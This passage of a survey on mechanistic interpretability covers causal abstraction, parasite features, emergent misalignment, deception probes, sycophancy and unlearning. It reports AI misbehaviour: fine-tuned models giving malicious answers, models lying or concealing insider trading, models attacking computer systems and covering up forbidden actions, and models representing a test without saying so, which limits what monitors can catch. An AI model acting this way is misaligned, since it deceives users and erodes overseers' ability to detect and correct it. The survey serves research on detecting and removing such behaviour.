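To test it, a researcher chooses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose both pairs match in the base, so the answer is yes, but the first pair differs in the source. If B₁ takes its value from the source while everything else stays as in the base, the algorithm's answer changes to no. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, by copying the activity thought to store B₁ from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the network's answer also becomes no. This swap, called an interchange intervention, is the same operation as activation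 patching, except that the researcher uses the algorithm to predict each result in advance. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

It is hard to know which activity to copy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network in which two neurons store B₁ and two others store B₂. Trained networks rarely store values in separate neurons like this. In earlier work on a network that had learned this task, researchers could not match the algorithm's steps to separate sets of neurons, because each step's value was spread over many of them. They succeeded after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. A reversible recoding of this kind is called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, trains the map to make the interchange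 interventions succeed.

Training the map introduces a new risk, since the map may supply part of the computation itself.

### When the map does the computing

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the same task that shows how this could happen. One of its internal values, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, but no other part of the circuit uses it. Another, D₂, holds the final answer, computed directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂.

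We can recode the circuit by setting B₁ equal to D₁ and setting B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 when they differ. This recoding is reversible, and B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. In a run where both pairs match, all these values are 1. If we then replace B₁ with 0, converting back gives D₁ = 0. Since B₂ is still 1, D₂ must equal D₁, so D₂ also becomes 0 and the answer changes to no, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too. The circuit passes the test perfectly, even though the recoding, not the circuit, compares B₁ with B₂.

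Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such maps exist very generally. If any reversible function may serve as the map, then any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
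- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. A hidden state still determines the whole input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover that input and compute whatever the algorithm would compute. The map can then select a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts, since some state leads to each output. Constructing this map requires perfect knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data.

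It also doesn't cover untrained networks, since they don't solve the task, so the evidence for those is experimental. The researchers used an IOI algorithm that checks whether the names come in the order "A and B ... A" or "A and B ... B" and answers accordingly. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million or more had learned the task. Yet with flexible non-linear maps, they could align the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, which had random weights. On the task with two pairs of objects, the accuracy for an untrained network was above 80%.

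A network with random weights hasn't learned to track who gave a drink to whom, so in these cases the map must have learned the task. However, one deliberately odd algorithm for the two-pair task stores a full copy of the first object, and no map aligned it with more than about 50% accuracy, even in trained networks. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. The claim about "any algorithm" therefore holds for the maps that exist in theory, but not for those the researchers could train.

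Testing on new data can expose some of these false alignments. The IOI alignment failed on sentences with names that weren't used to train the map, so the map had probably memorized facts about particular names. Requiring alignments to hold for new names would have ruled it out. But the maps for the two-pair task worked on new inputs, including in the untrained network, so this kind of test isn't enough on its own.

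Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, ordinary physical objects implement every computation of a certain simple kind, and in 1992 John Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running a word processor. This requires only a mapping that labels the wall's successive states as the program's successive states. Many philosophers replied that a real implementation must also match the program's causal structure, including what would have happened under other conditions. Interchange interventions test this for the conditions they cover. The theorem shows that matching the causal structure is not enough unless something also limits the mapping.

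### Are linear maps safe?

An obvious limit is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which can change coordinates but can't compute an XOR or look up a name. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention another reason to use them: if a linear map can read a value, later parts of the network can probably read it easily too. They knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, although researchers have found non-linear codes in small recurrent networks.

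In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model appeared to implement the IOI algorithm at every stage of training when they used the most complicated maps. With linear maps, the alignment came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as it should in a useful test. The researchers say this result inclines them toward linear maps, but they can't formally justify the preference. A linear search will also miss any values that a model stores non-linearly.

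Linear maps can also produce false alignments. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that matches verbs to subjects correctly and also happens to encode the subject's gender, which has no effect on the verb. A linear map can make gender seem to affect the verb, for example, in a model with two internal numbers, g and s. The value of g is 1 for "the woman" and −1 for "the man". The value of s is −1 for all singular subjects, and the model writes "are" instead of "is" only if s is positive.

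We can recode the state as g and r, where r = s − g. For "the man", g is −1 and r is 0. If we replace g with 1, its value for "the woman", and leave r alone, converting back gives s = r + g = 1, so the model now writes "are". The reverse swap gives s = −3, and the model writes "is". Someone who saw only these swaps would conclude that the model makes verbs plural for women. In fact, g has no effect on s without this recoding.

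Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists if one direction in the model's activity cleanly separates two groups of inputs, another direction controls the output, and the inputs within each group are similar enough. The two directions can be unrelated. A version of the theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

Maps only slightly more flexible than rotations produced the gender illusion in Pythia-1B. That explanation was implausible to begin with. A second case is more worrying because an established benchmark had proposed the algorithm as plausible. To add 27 and 64, a model could add the ones digits, compute whether to carry a one, and use that value when it adds the tens. If it works this way, swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers using rotations had failed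 to find such a carry value in Llama-3.1-8B. The slightly more flexible maps yielded one that did well on the interchange test.

It was probably a parasite. When the researchers moved the model's state within the two dimensions that the map had found, the output changed along a direction at right angles to the one separating sums with a carry from sums without. The two directions overlapped in a genuine case, the agreement in number between a subject and its verb. Removing the two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. As the researchers acknowledge, self-repair could hide the loss of a part that the model uses, so the ablation isn't conclusive by itself. These results also don't rule out a carry value elsewhere in Llama.

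The paper suggests that parasite features are pervasive, but it tests only a handful of tasks. Plain rotations did noticeably worse than the more flexible maps on both main tasks, so the traditional restriction to rotations still offers some protection in practice.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations have to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict the network's behavior and change it as intended. An engineer who wants to know which inputs switch on the four-unit XOR network doesn't need to know whether the first pair of units or the second is responsible.

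Pragmatism works only while the explanations agree about whatever the engineer plans to do next. The explanations based on the two pairs of units predict the same output for every input, but different results if someone deletes h₁ and h₂. Someone who wants to disable XOR needs to know about both pairs. A pragmatist therefore still has to compare explanations with a particular purpose in mind, because two that work equally well for prediction may not work equally well for repair.

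### Stricter criteria

Those who want a unique explanation can add requirements. The most common is minimality, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of the term. Its example is a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and five parts. One part outputs x₂, two output x₁, and two output the XOR of x₁ and x₂. The network takes the XOR of all five outputs, which equals x₂ because the two identical pairs cancel out.

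If removing a part means setting it to 0, eight of the 32 possible sets of parts still compute x₂. If we require that removing any one part breaks the circuit, the part that outputs x₂ passes, but so does a circuit made of that part and both copies of x₁. Removing either copy leaves the other uncanceled, although removing both at once leaves a circuit that still works. If we instead require that no smaller set inside the circuit works, five circuits remain: the x₂ part alone, and four pairs that combine an x₁ with an XOR. Only requiring the fewest parts overall gives a unique answer here, and it doesn't in the hand-built network with four units, where two separate circuits tie with two units each. A network also may not use its smallest working circuit, and in this one all five parts feed the output equally.

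More varied tests can narrow the choice further. A series of online posts, *Which Circuit Is It?*, tries to choose among competing subcircuits of small networks. Its second post, *how far can observation take us*, reports that comparing the subcircuits' inputs and outputs is not enough to pick one, even with inputs far outside the training data. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that counterfactual tests narrowed the candidates further than observation or simple interventions had, but did not settle which edges belonged to the circuit. The post suggests that researchers may have to study the weights as well as the activity.

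Li and Subramani would also require circuits to be consistent across prompts and specific to their task. Component circuits and neuron circuits each tended to fail one of these tests, so Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse a unit for this purpose and neurons too fine. Stricter criteria can therefore rule out every explanation, or still leave more than one.

Requiring necessity is especially awkward in a degenerate network because it would rule out genuine pathways that can replace each other, unless the researcher knows to remove them together. The requirement would still help rule out parasite features, because removing them does little damage.

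### Treating equivalent explanations as one

A third response is to count equivalent explanations as one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Because many circuits can fit one interpretation and many interpretations can fit one circuit, Sun and Toneva compare families of implementations rather than individual pairs.

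Philosophers of mind use the term multiple realization for the idea that one algorithm can have many implementations. In 1967 Putnam argued that pain can't be a particular state of the human brain, because an octopus can presumably feel pain too and its brain is built very differently. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes and effects, which different kinds of matter can realize. On this view, differences in wiring alone don't show that two systems work differently at the functional level.

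Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They take two models and create variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether each model's internal activity is closer to that of its own variants or to that of the other model, after allowing for linear changes of coordinates. If the two models share an interpretation, neither should be systematically closer to its own variants. Sun and Toneva can compute a score for this, called congruity, without specifying the algorithm. It is 1 when the comparison doesn't distinguish the models and 0 when each is always closer to its own variants.

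The researchers first tested congruity on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, four based on sorting and two on counting. They then converted the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and was 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score reflects degrees of similarity, which is useful for cases like the clock and the pizza, where researchers disagree about how different two algorithms must be to count as distinct.

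They then studied IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which earlier researchers had found to use somewhat different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, a researcher could study the small one and apply the results to the large one.

The IOI result is weaker evidence than the result with the six programs, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, either of which could make their internal activity differ even if the algorithm were the same. A few pairs from different families scored higher than the rest, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why. The answer also depends on the level of description, since Schiffman's broader comparison found a similar two-stage computation for IOI in GPT-2 and in models from three other companies.

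The method also relies on the earlier steps whose problems it is meant to reduce. To create variants, a researcher needs to know which components lie outside the circuit. If the model has several circuits, the answer depends on which one the search happened to find. Whether a network implements an interpretation also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Sun and Toneva point out that if every map is allowed, the problem raised by Sutter and colleagues returns. Nearly any network that gives the right outputs then implements nearly any algorithm for the task, so the definition would treat sorting and counting as equivalent.

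## Do unwanted behaviors in language models have a single internal source?

Most of the circuits in the previous sections carry out small tasks, such as completing a name or closing a bracket. The number of mechanisms behind a behavior matters more when the behavior is harmful, because anyone trying to detect or stop it has to know where to look. Much of the best evidence for a single source comes from an odd effect of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small, specialized dataset).

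### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the model must have learned something besides how to write bad code.

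*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that the effect isn't specific to code. The team generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For instance, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

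The same thing happened when the researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, only by rewarding wrong answers, without giving it any answers to copy. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, the researchers suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents.

### Persona features

To find out what that might be, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. Researchers can turn a feature up or down by adding a multiple of its direction while the model runs, which they call steering.

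The list had 2.1 million features. The researchers measured each feature's activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and kept 1,000 that had become more active. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent. Turning these ten features down reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

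The most powerful of the ten features responds mainly to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. The change in this feature after fine-tuning was enough to separate every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. The feature also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

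This suggests that fine-tuning can change which character a language model imitates. The model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. When fine-tuning rewards wrong answers about cars, the model could learn thousands of separate errors, or it could imitate more strongly a character who would make them all. The second change is easier, but it also affects the model's answers on other subjects, such as banks and dictators.

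Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

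### One direction in several models

If different kinds of bad training data all strengthen the same character, the resulting models should be similar internally. Anna Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training nine adapters, which are very small additions to its weights. They then extracted a single "misalignment direction" from the model's activations. Removing this direction also suppressed misalignment in versions of the model trained on other datasets and with larger adapters.

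In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the shared structure in the same Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on identical responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were the same, the difference in activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four fields, including medicine and code, Nadaf reduced these differences to a subspace of four directions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

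Nadaf then tested the effects of removing and adding this structure. Fine-tuning on harmful advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0%. When a random subspace of the same size was removed instead, the rate was 27.5%. Adding the persona direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment step by step from 0% to 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

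Other researchers had trained three published models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. These models had also shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

This is about as strong as evidence for a single source could be. The structure exists before the harmful training, differently trained models converge on it, removing it prevents the behavior, and adding it produces the behavior. Nadaf also tested whether the weight directions that carry the misalignment are degenerate, meaning that the loss is unusually flat along them, which would explain why a model drifts along them so readily. The directions were not degenerate. The loss rose quadratically along every direction measured, and overall about seven times as steeply as along random directions.

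Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The fine-tuning that produced no broad misalignment also failed to teach the model the narrow bad advice. Its score on that task fell from 0.90 to 0, so the subspace may be needed for giving bad advice of any kind, which would have left nothing to generalize. Nadaf points out that the same grader judged both outcomes, so they aren't independent. Nadaf also fine-tuned the model on the original insecure code and on the version framed as educational. The educational version produced slightly more misalignment (4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.8% to 5.2%), so the contrast that originally defined the phenomenon did not appear.

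*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and describes emergent misalignment as brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on differences in response length between the datasets. It also reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of misalignment. This is hard to reconcile with the consistent features found in GPT-4o, though the difference may come from the models and datasets used.

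In GPT-4o, the feature that best predicts misalignment is one of ten that can cause it. A single misalignment score hides which of these features are active and how their effects differ. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce falsehoods. The training data also affected which features became more active. Training on obviously wrong advice mainly strengthened features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement.

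### Detectors that miss other kinds of deception

For deception, the evidence points more clearly toward several internal signatures. Researchers often look for deception with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activity as it processed factual statements after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They left out the last few words of each statement so that the probe would learn to detect the intention to deceive rather than whether the statement was false. The probe transferred well to more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading.

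*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses from Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model. The probe was scored by AUC, the probability that it rates a random deceptive response above a random honest one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe averaged 0.69. Its highest score was 0.98, on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie. Its lowest was 0.37, on a test in which the model lies under pressure about facts it knows. On that test, the probe tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

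In one example, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company, even by leaving things out, and then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have been responding to the conflict between the answer and the assigned role, which called for a lie.

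They then trained probes on instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Using the best of these probes for each dataset gave an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the best single probe across all ten. Some of that gain is luck, because they picked the best of many probes after seeing the results, but not all of it is. When they chose a probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

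The 16 probes overlapped in what they detected, though. Six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe ranked among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

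A probe that fails on a new kind of lie is also weak evidence that the lie has a separate mechanism. A probe can use anything that differs between its two sets of training examples, including features that play no part in producing the lie. If those features are missing from the new examples, the probe will fail even if the mechanism is the same. Steering is a more direct test because it changes what the model does. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) applied both methods to lies a model tells when instructed and lies it tells unprompted, and found that the ability to detect deception and the ability to control it do not always go together.

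The same study describes a similar split that bears on hallucination, models' tendency to make up facts. Galeone and colleagues found in 2026 that the direction representing whether a model recognizes a subject is at right angles to the direction governing whether it declines to answer questions about it. A model could therefore represent a subject as unfamiliar and still answer questions about it, so a detector for unfamiliar subjects would not necessarily let anyone control whether the model answers.

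### Two kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a better test case because researchers have steered its forms separately. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviors in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so its false agreement did not come from ignorance. They calculated a direction for each behavior by subtracting the model's average activity without the behavior from its average activity with it.

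In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 they were almost at right angles, with a similarity of 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. When the researchers steered toward false agreement, its rate changed by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the rates of the other two behaviors changed by at most about one point.

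The evidence that praise and agreement are separate is convincing, and similar results in two other models support it. The evidence that true and false agreement are separate is weaker. Before steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost never with a false one. The researchers steered false agreement up and true agreement down. A single direction for agreement could produce the same pattern, because true agreement had no room to rise and false agreement had almost no room to fall.

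The right angle doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the model represents agreement with a direction a and the truth of the claim with a perpendicular direction t. True agreement then corresponds to a + t and false agreement to a − t. Multiplying the two gives

(a + t) · (a − t) = |a|² − |t|²

which is zero when a and t are equally long. In early layers, where the model has not yet worked out whether the claim is true, t is short and the two directions almost coincide. In later layers they would separate, as they did in the experiment, even if the model had only one signal for agreement.

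A harder test, using a set of common misconceptions, avoids much of the problem with limits. Before steering, the model endorsed false claims in 49.8% of its answers, so that rate could rise or fall substantially. Steering toward false agreement still changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as true agreement. Steering along the direction for true agreement was less selective, with a ratio of 2.9.

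Vennemeyer and colleagues explain why one direction can steer "sycophancy" as a whole, as other researchers had already done, even if sycophancy has no single source. A direction calculated from examples of different forms overlaps with the direction for each form. For instance, if two forms have perpendicular directions of equal length, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so adding it strengthens both.

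### Different directions with the same effect

Conversely, several steering directions can change one behavior in the same way. If a model's later layers depend only on the sum of two internal numbers, x and y, then adding 2 to x has the same effect as adding 2 to y, although these directions are perpendicular. Subtracting 1 from x and adding 3 to y also has that effect, and this direction points partly opposite to the first.

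Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the general argument. For small changes, adding a vector v to a layer changes the output logits by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix of the logits' sensitivities to each number in that layer. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and tests of the model's output can't tell which one represents the behavior. But this doesn't give the model a second mechanism. Later layers ignore v₀, just as they ignored the free directions in an attention head's weights. In the example with x and y, every working vector acts through the same sum.

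Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. In one, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and found that the results changed little. But the altered vectors still contained the whole original, and a random direction among thousands usually has little effect on anything. In another, they compared steering vectors from two extraction methods, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to +0.32, and found that the two had similar effects. However, they measured similarity by comparing the two sets of steered answers with each other, and those answers would also differ little if neither vector had much effect. This is a real possibility for the pair at −0.54. The second method finds the line along which activity varies most but doesn't determine which way along it the vector should point, so there was no particular reason to expect that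 vector to push the trait in the intended direction.

The ten features in GPT-4o are better evidence, because each had a clear effect when the researchers turned it up and the opposite effect when they turned it down. Their directions are more similar to each other than those of random features, but not the same. The features are interchangeable only in their effect on the overall misalignment score, since they lead to different kinds of misbehavior.

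### Sources and meeting points

Many of these findings fit together if a behavior has several sources that act through one shared direction. Biologists call this arrangement a bow tie. Bacteria, for example, break down many kinds of food into a few common molecules, the knot of the bow tie, and use them to build many different products. A cell can't grow without these molecules, but their presence doesn't show which food they came from.

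A direction in the residual stream can be a knot of this kind because every earlier component can add to it and every later one can read it. Training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code might strengthen different components that all write to a "reckless character" direction. Removing that direction would then stop the misbehavior in every model, and adding it would start the misbehavior in any of them, even if no one component had been strengthened in all of them. Similarly, adding potassium current restored normal firing in the overactive rat neurons without showing which current had changed.

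To tell whether the behaviors have a single source or several mechanisms that converge on the same direction, researchers therefore have to intervene further upstream. Suppose they have found a group of components, A, that writes to the shared direction in one misaligned model. The table shows what they should see when they intervene across a range of models and prompts.

| Intervention | A is the only source | A and B both feed the direction | Some routes bypass the direction |
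|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction | Behavior stops | Behavior stops | Behavior partly survives |
| Add the direction | Behavior starts | Behavior starts | Behavior starts |
| Remove A | Behavior stops | Behavior survives wherever B is active | Behavior survives wherever another route is active |

Only experiments in the third row can distinguish one source from two, but most experiments on emergent misalignment belong in the first two rows. Researchers should also measure the shared direction after removing A. If it stays strong, something else is producing it, although that could be a backup that became active only because A was removed. Removing A and B separately and then together would show whether they account for the whole behavior.

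Some results already suggest several sources. In the minimal model that Soligo and colleagues built, six of the nine adapters contributed to general misalignment, and two contributed only in the field of the training data. The six could still be successive steps of one route, so it matters to remove them both separately and together. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, including in emergently misaligned models, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Such comparisons could supply the candidates for A and B.

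Nadaf's work also suggests that the persona direction is not the only source of misalignment. Removing it during fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely, but removing it from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, with an uncertainty range of 17% to 52%. A model may need the direction to learn the behavior but rely on it much less to carry it out afterward. Nadaf notes that the remaining 64% could come from other pathways, or that removing the direction could be a weaker intervention after fine-tuning.

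For sycophancy, the shared part seems to come earlier. The two kinds of agreement begin with nearly the same direction and separate in later layers, so they look more like the outgoing half of a bow tie. Intervening early would affect both, including the agreement users want. Deception seems to involve a partly shared signal of intent and other signals that depend on the kind of lie.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

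Whether an unwanted behavior has one internal source or several matters more for some uses of interpretability than for others. A monitor that only has to detect misbehavior can track a point in the model where the sources converge, without tracking each source. Someone who wants to know why a model misbehaved, or whether it will do so again in a different setting, needs to identify the sources.

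On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original aim of understanding neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models think at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

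One reason Lindsey gives is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may no longer be enough to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it to the public. Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier.

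*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. One language model turns a vector of internal activity into a written description, and a second reconstructs the vector from that description. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

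A description like this can show what a model represents at one point without identifying the components that produced that representation. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the auditors checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

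When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it could not identify a single root cause in training for the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 had shown in one of them. The bias may have had several causes, or one that the investigators missed. Anthropic found that such reasoning was less common in its later models, and suspects that changes to their training were responsible.

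## Can an unwanted behavior be removed if it has several sources?

A painkiller that blocks one ion channel may fail if neurons can fire through another. Developers face the same problem when a language model's unwanted behavior has several sources. Their options for removing it differ mainly in the assumptions behind them about how many mechanisms produce the behavior and where those mechanisms are.

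| Strategy | What it assumes | What happens to a second source |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or cut a located part | No other part matters | It keeps working |
| Unlearn through further training | Training will change every part that matters | It may survive if it was inactive during that training |
| Filter the training data | A filter can recognize the documents that teach the behavior | It never forms, unless other documents teach it |
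| Distill an unlearned model into a fresh one | Inactive sources leave no trace in the outputs | The fresh model doesn't copy it if it was inactive |
| Route the behavior into chosen parameters | Training can gather the behavior in one place | It survives if it formed anywhere else |

### Editing a located part

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching for locating where a model stores a fact. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original values in a few neighboring layers at a time. If this makes "Seattle" likely again, those layers carry the information. Meng and colleagues used such results to choose where their editing method, ROME, should write a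 new fact. ROME makes a small change to the output matrix of a single MLP block.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer barely helped predict whether an edit at that layer would succeed. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

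Tracing had little variation to explain in this test, because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

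Their suggested explanation is close to degeneracy: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit can also succeed without changing the old memory. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a new memory that adds 10 to the logit of "Portland" outweighs an old one in another layer that adds 5 to "Seattle". The model gives the new answer but still stores the old one. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the editor found where the fact was stored, and even weaker evidence that the fact was removed.

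### Does better localization help?

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that tracing tends to find the wrong stage of recall to edit. When a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, MLP blocks first look up the sport and add it to the athlete's vector. Later components extract it and put it into the form the prompt calls for. Tracing scores components by their effect on the output, so it favors the later stage. An edit there may block one route to the output but leave the knowledge available through others.

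Guo and colleagues edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sports they associated with 16 or 64 athletes. They trained either the lookup layers or an equally large set of parameters selected by tracing. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions about the athletes. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after tracing-based edits, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. A probe also showed that after tracing-based edits, the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly.

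These results are consistent with several extraction routes drawing on one store of knowledge, so that changing the store affects every route. However, the relearning result comes from a single task. In the other tasks, the models relearned so easily or so poorly that the choice of parameters made no difference.

Other experiments found no benefit from localization. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing random regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions that localization identified. Such disagreements are hard to settle in an ordinary model because nobody knows where it really stores a fact.

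Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They continued training two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included the personal details of 1,200 fictional people. They split the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three leading unlearning methods to three of the groups and measured whether the methods had changed the right weights. The score is an AUC, as for the deception probes, and reflects how well signs of the intended change separate the target weights from the rest.

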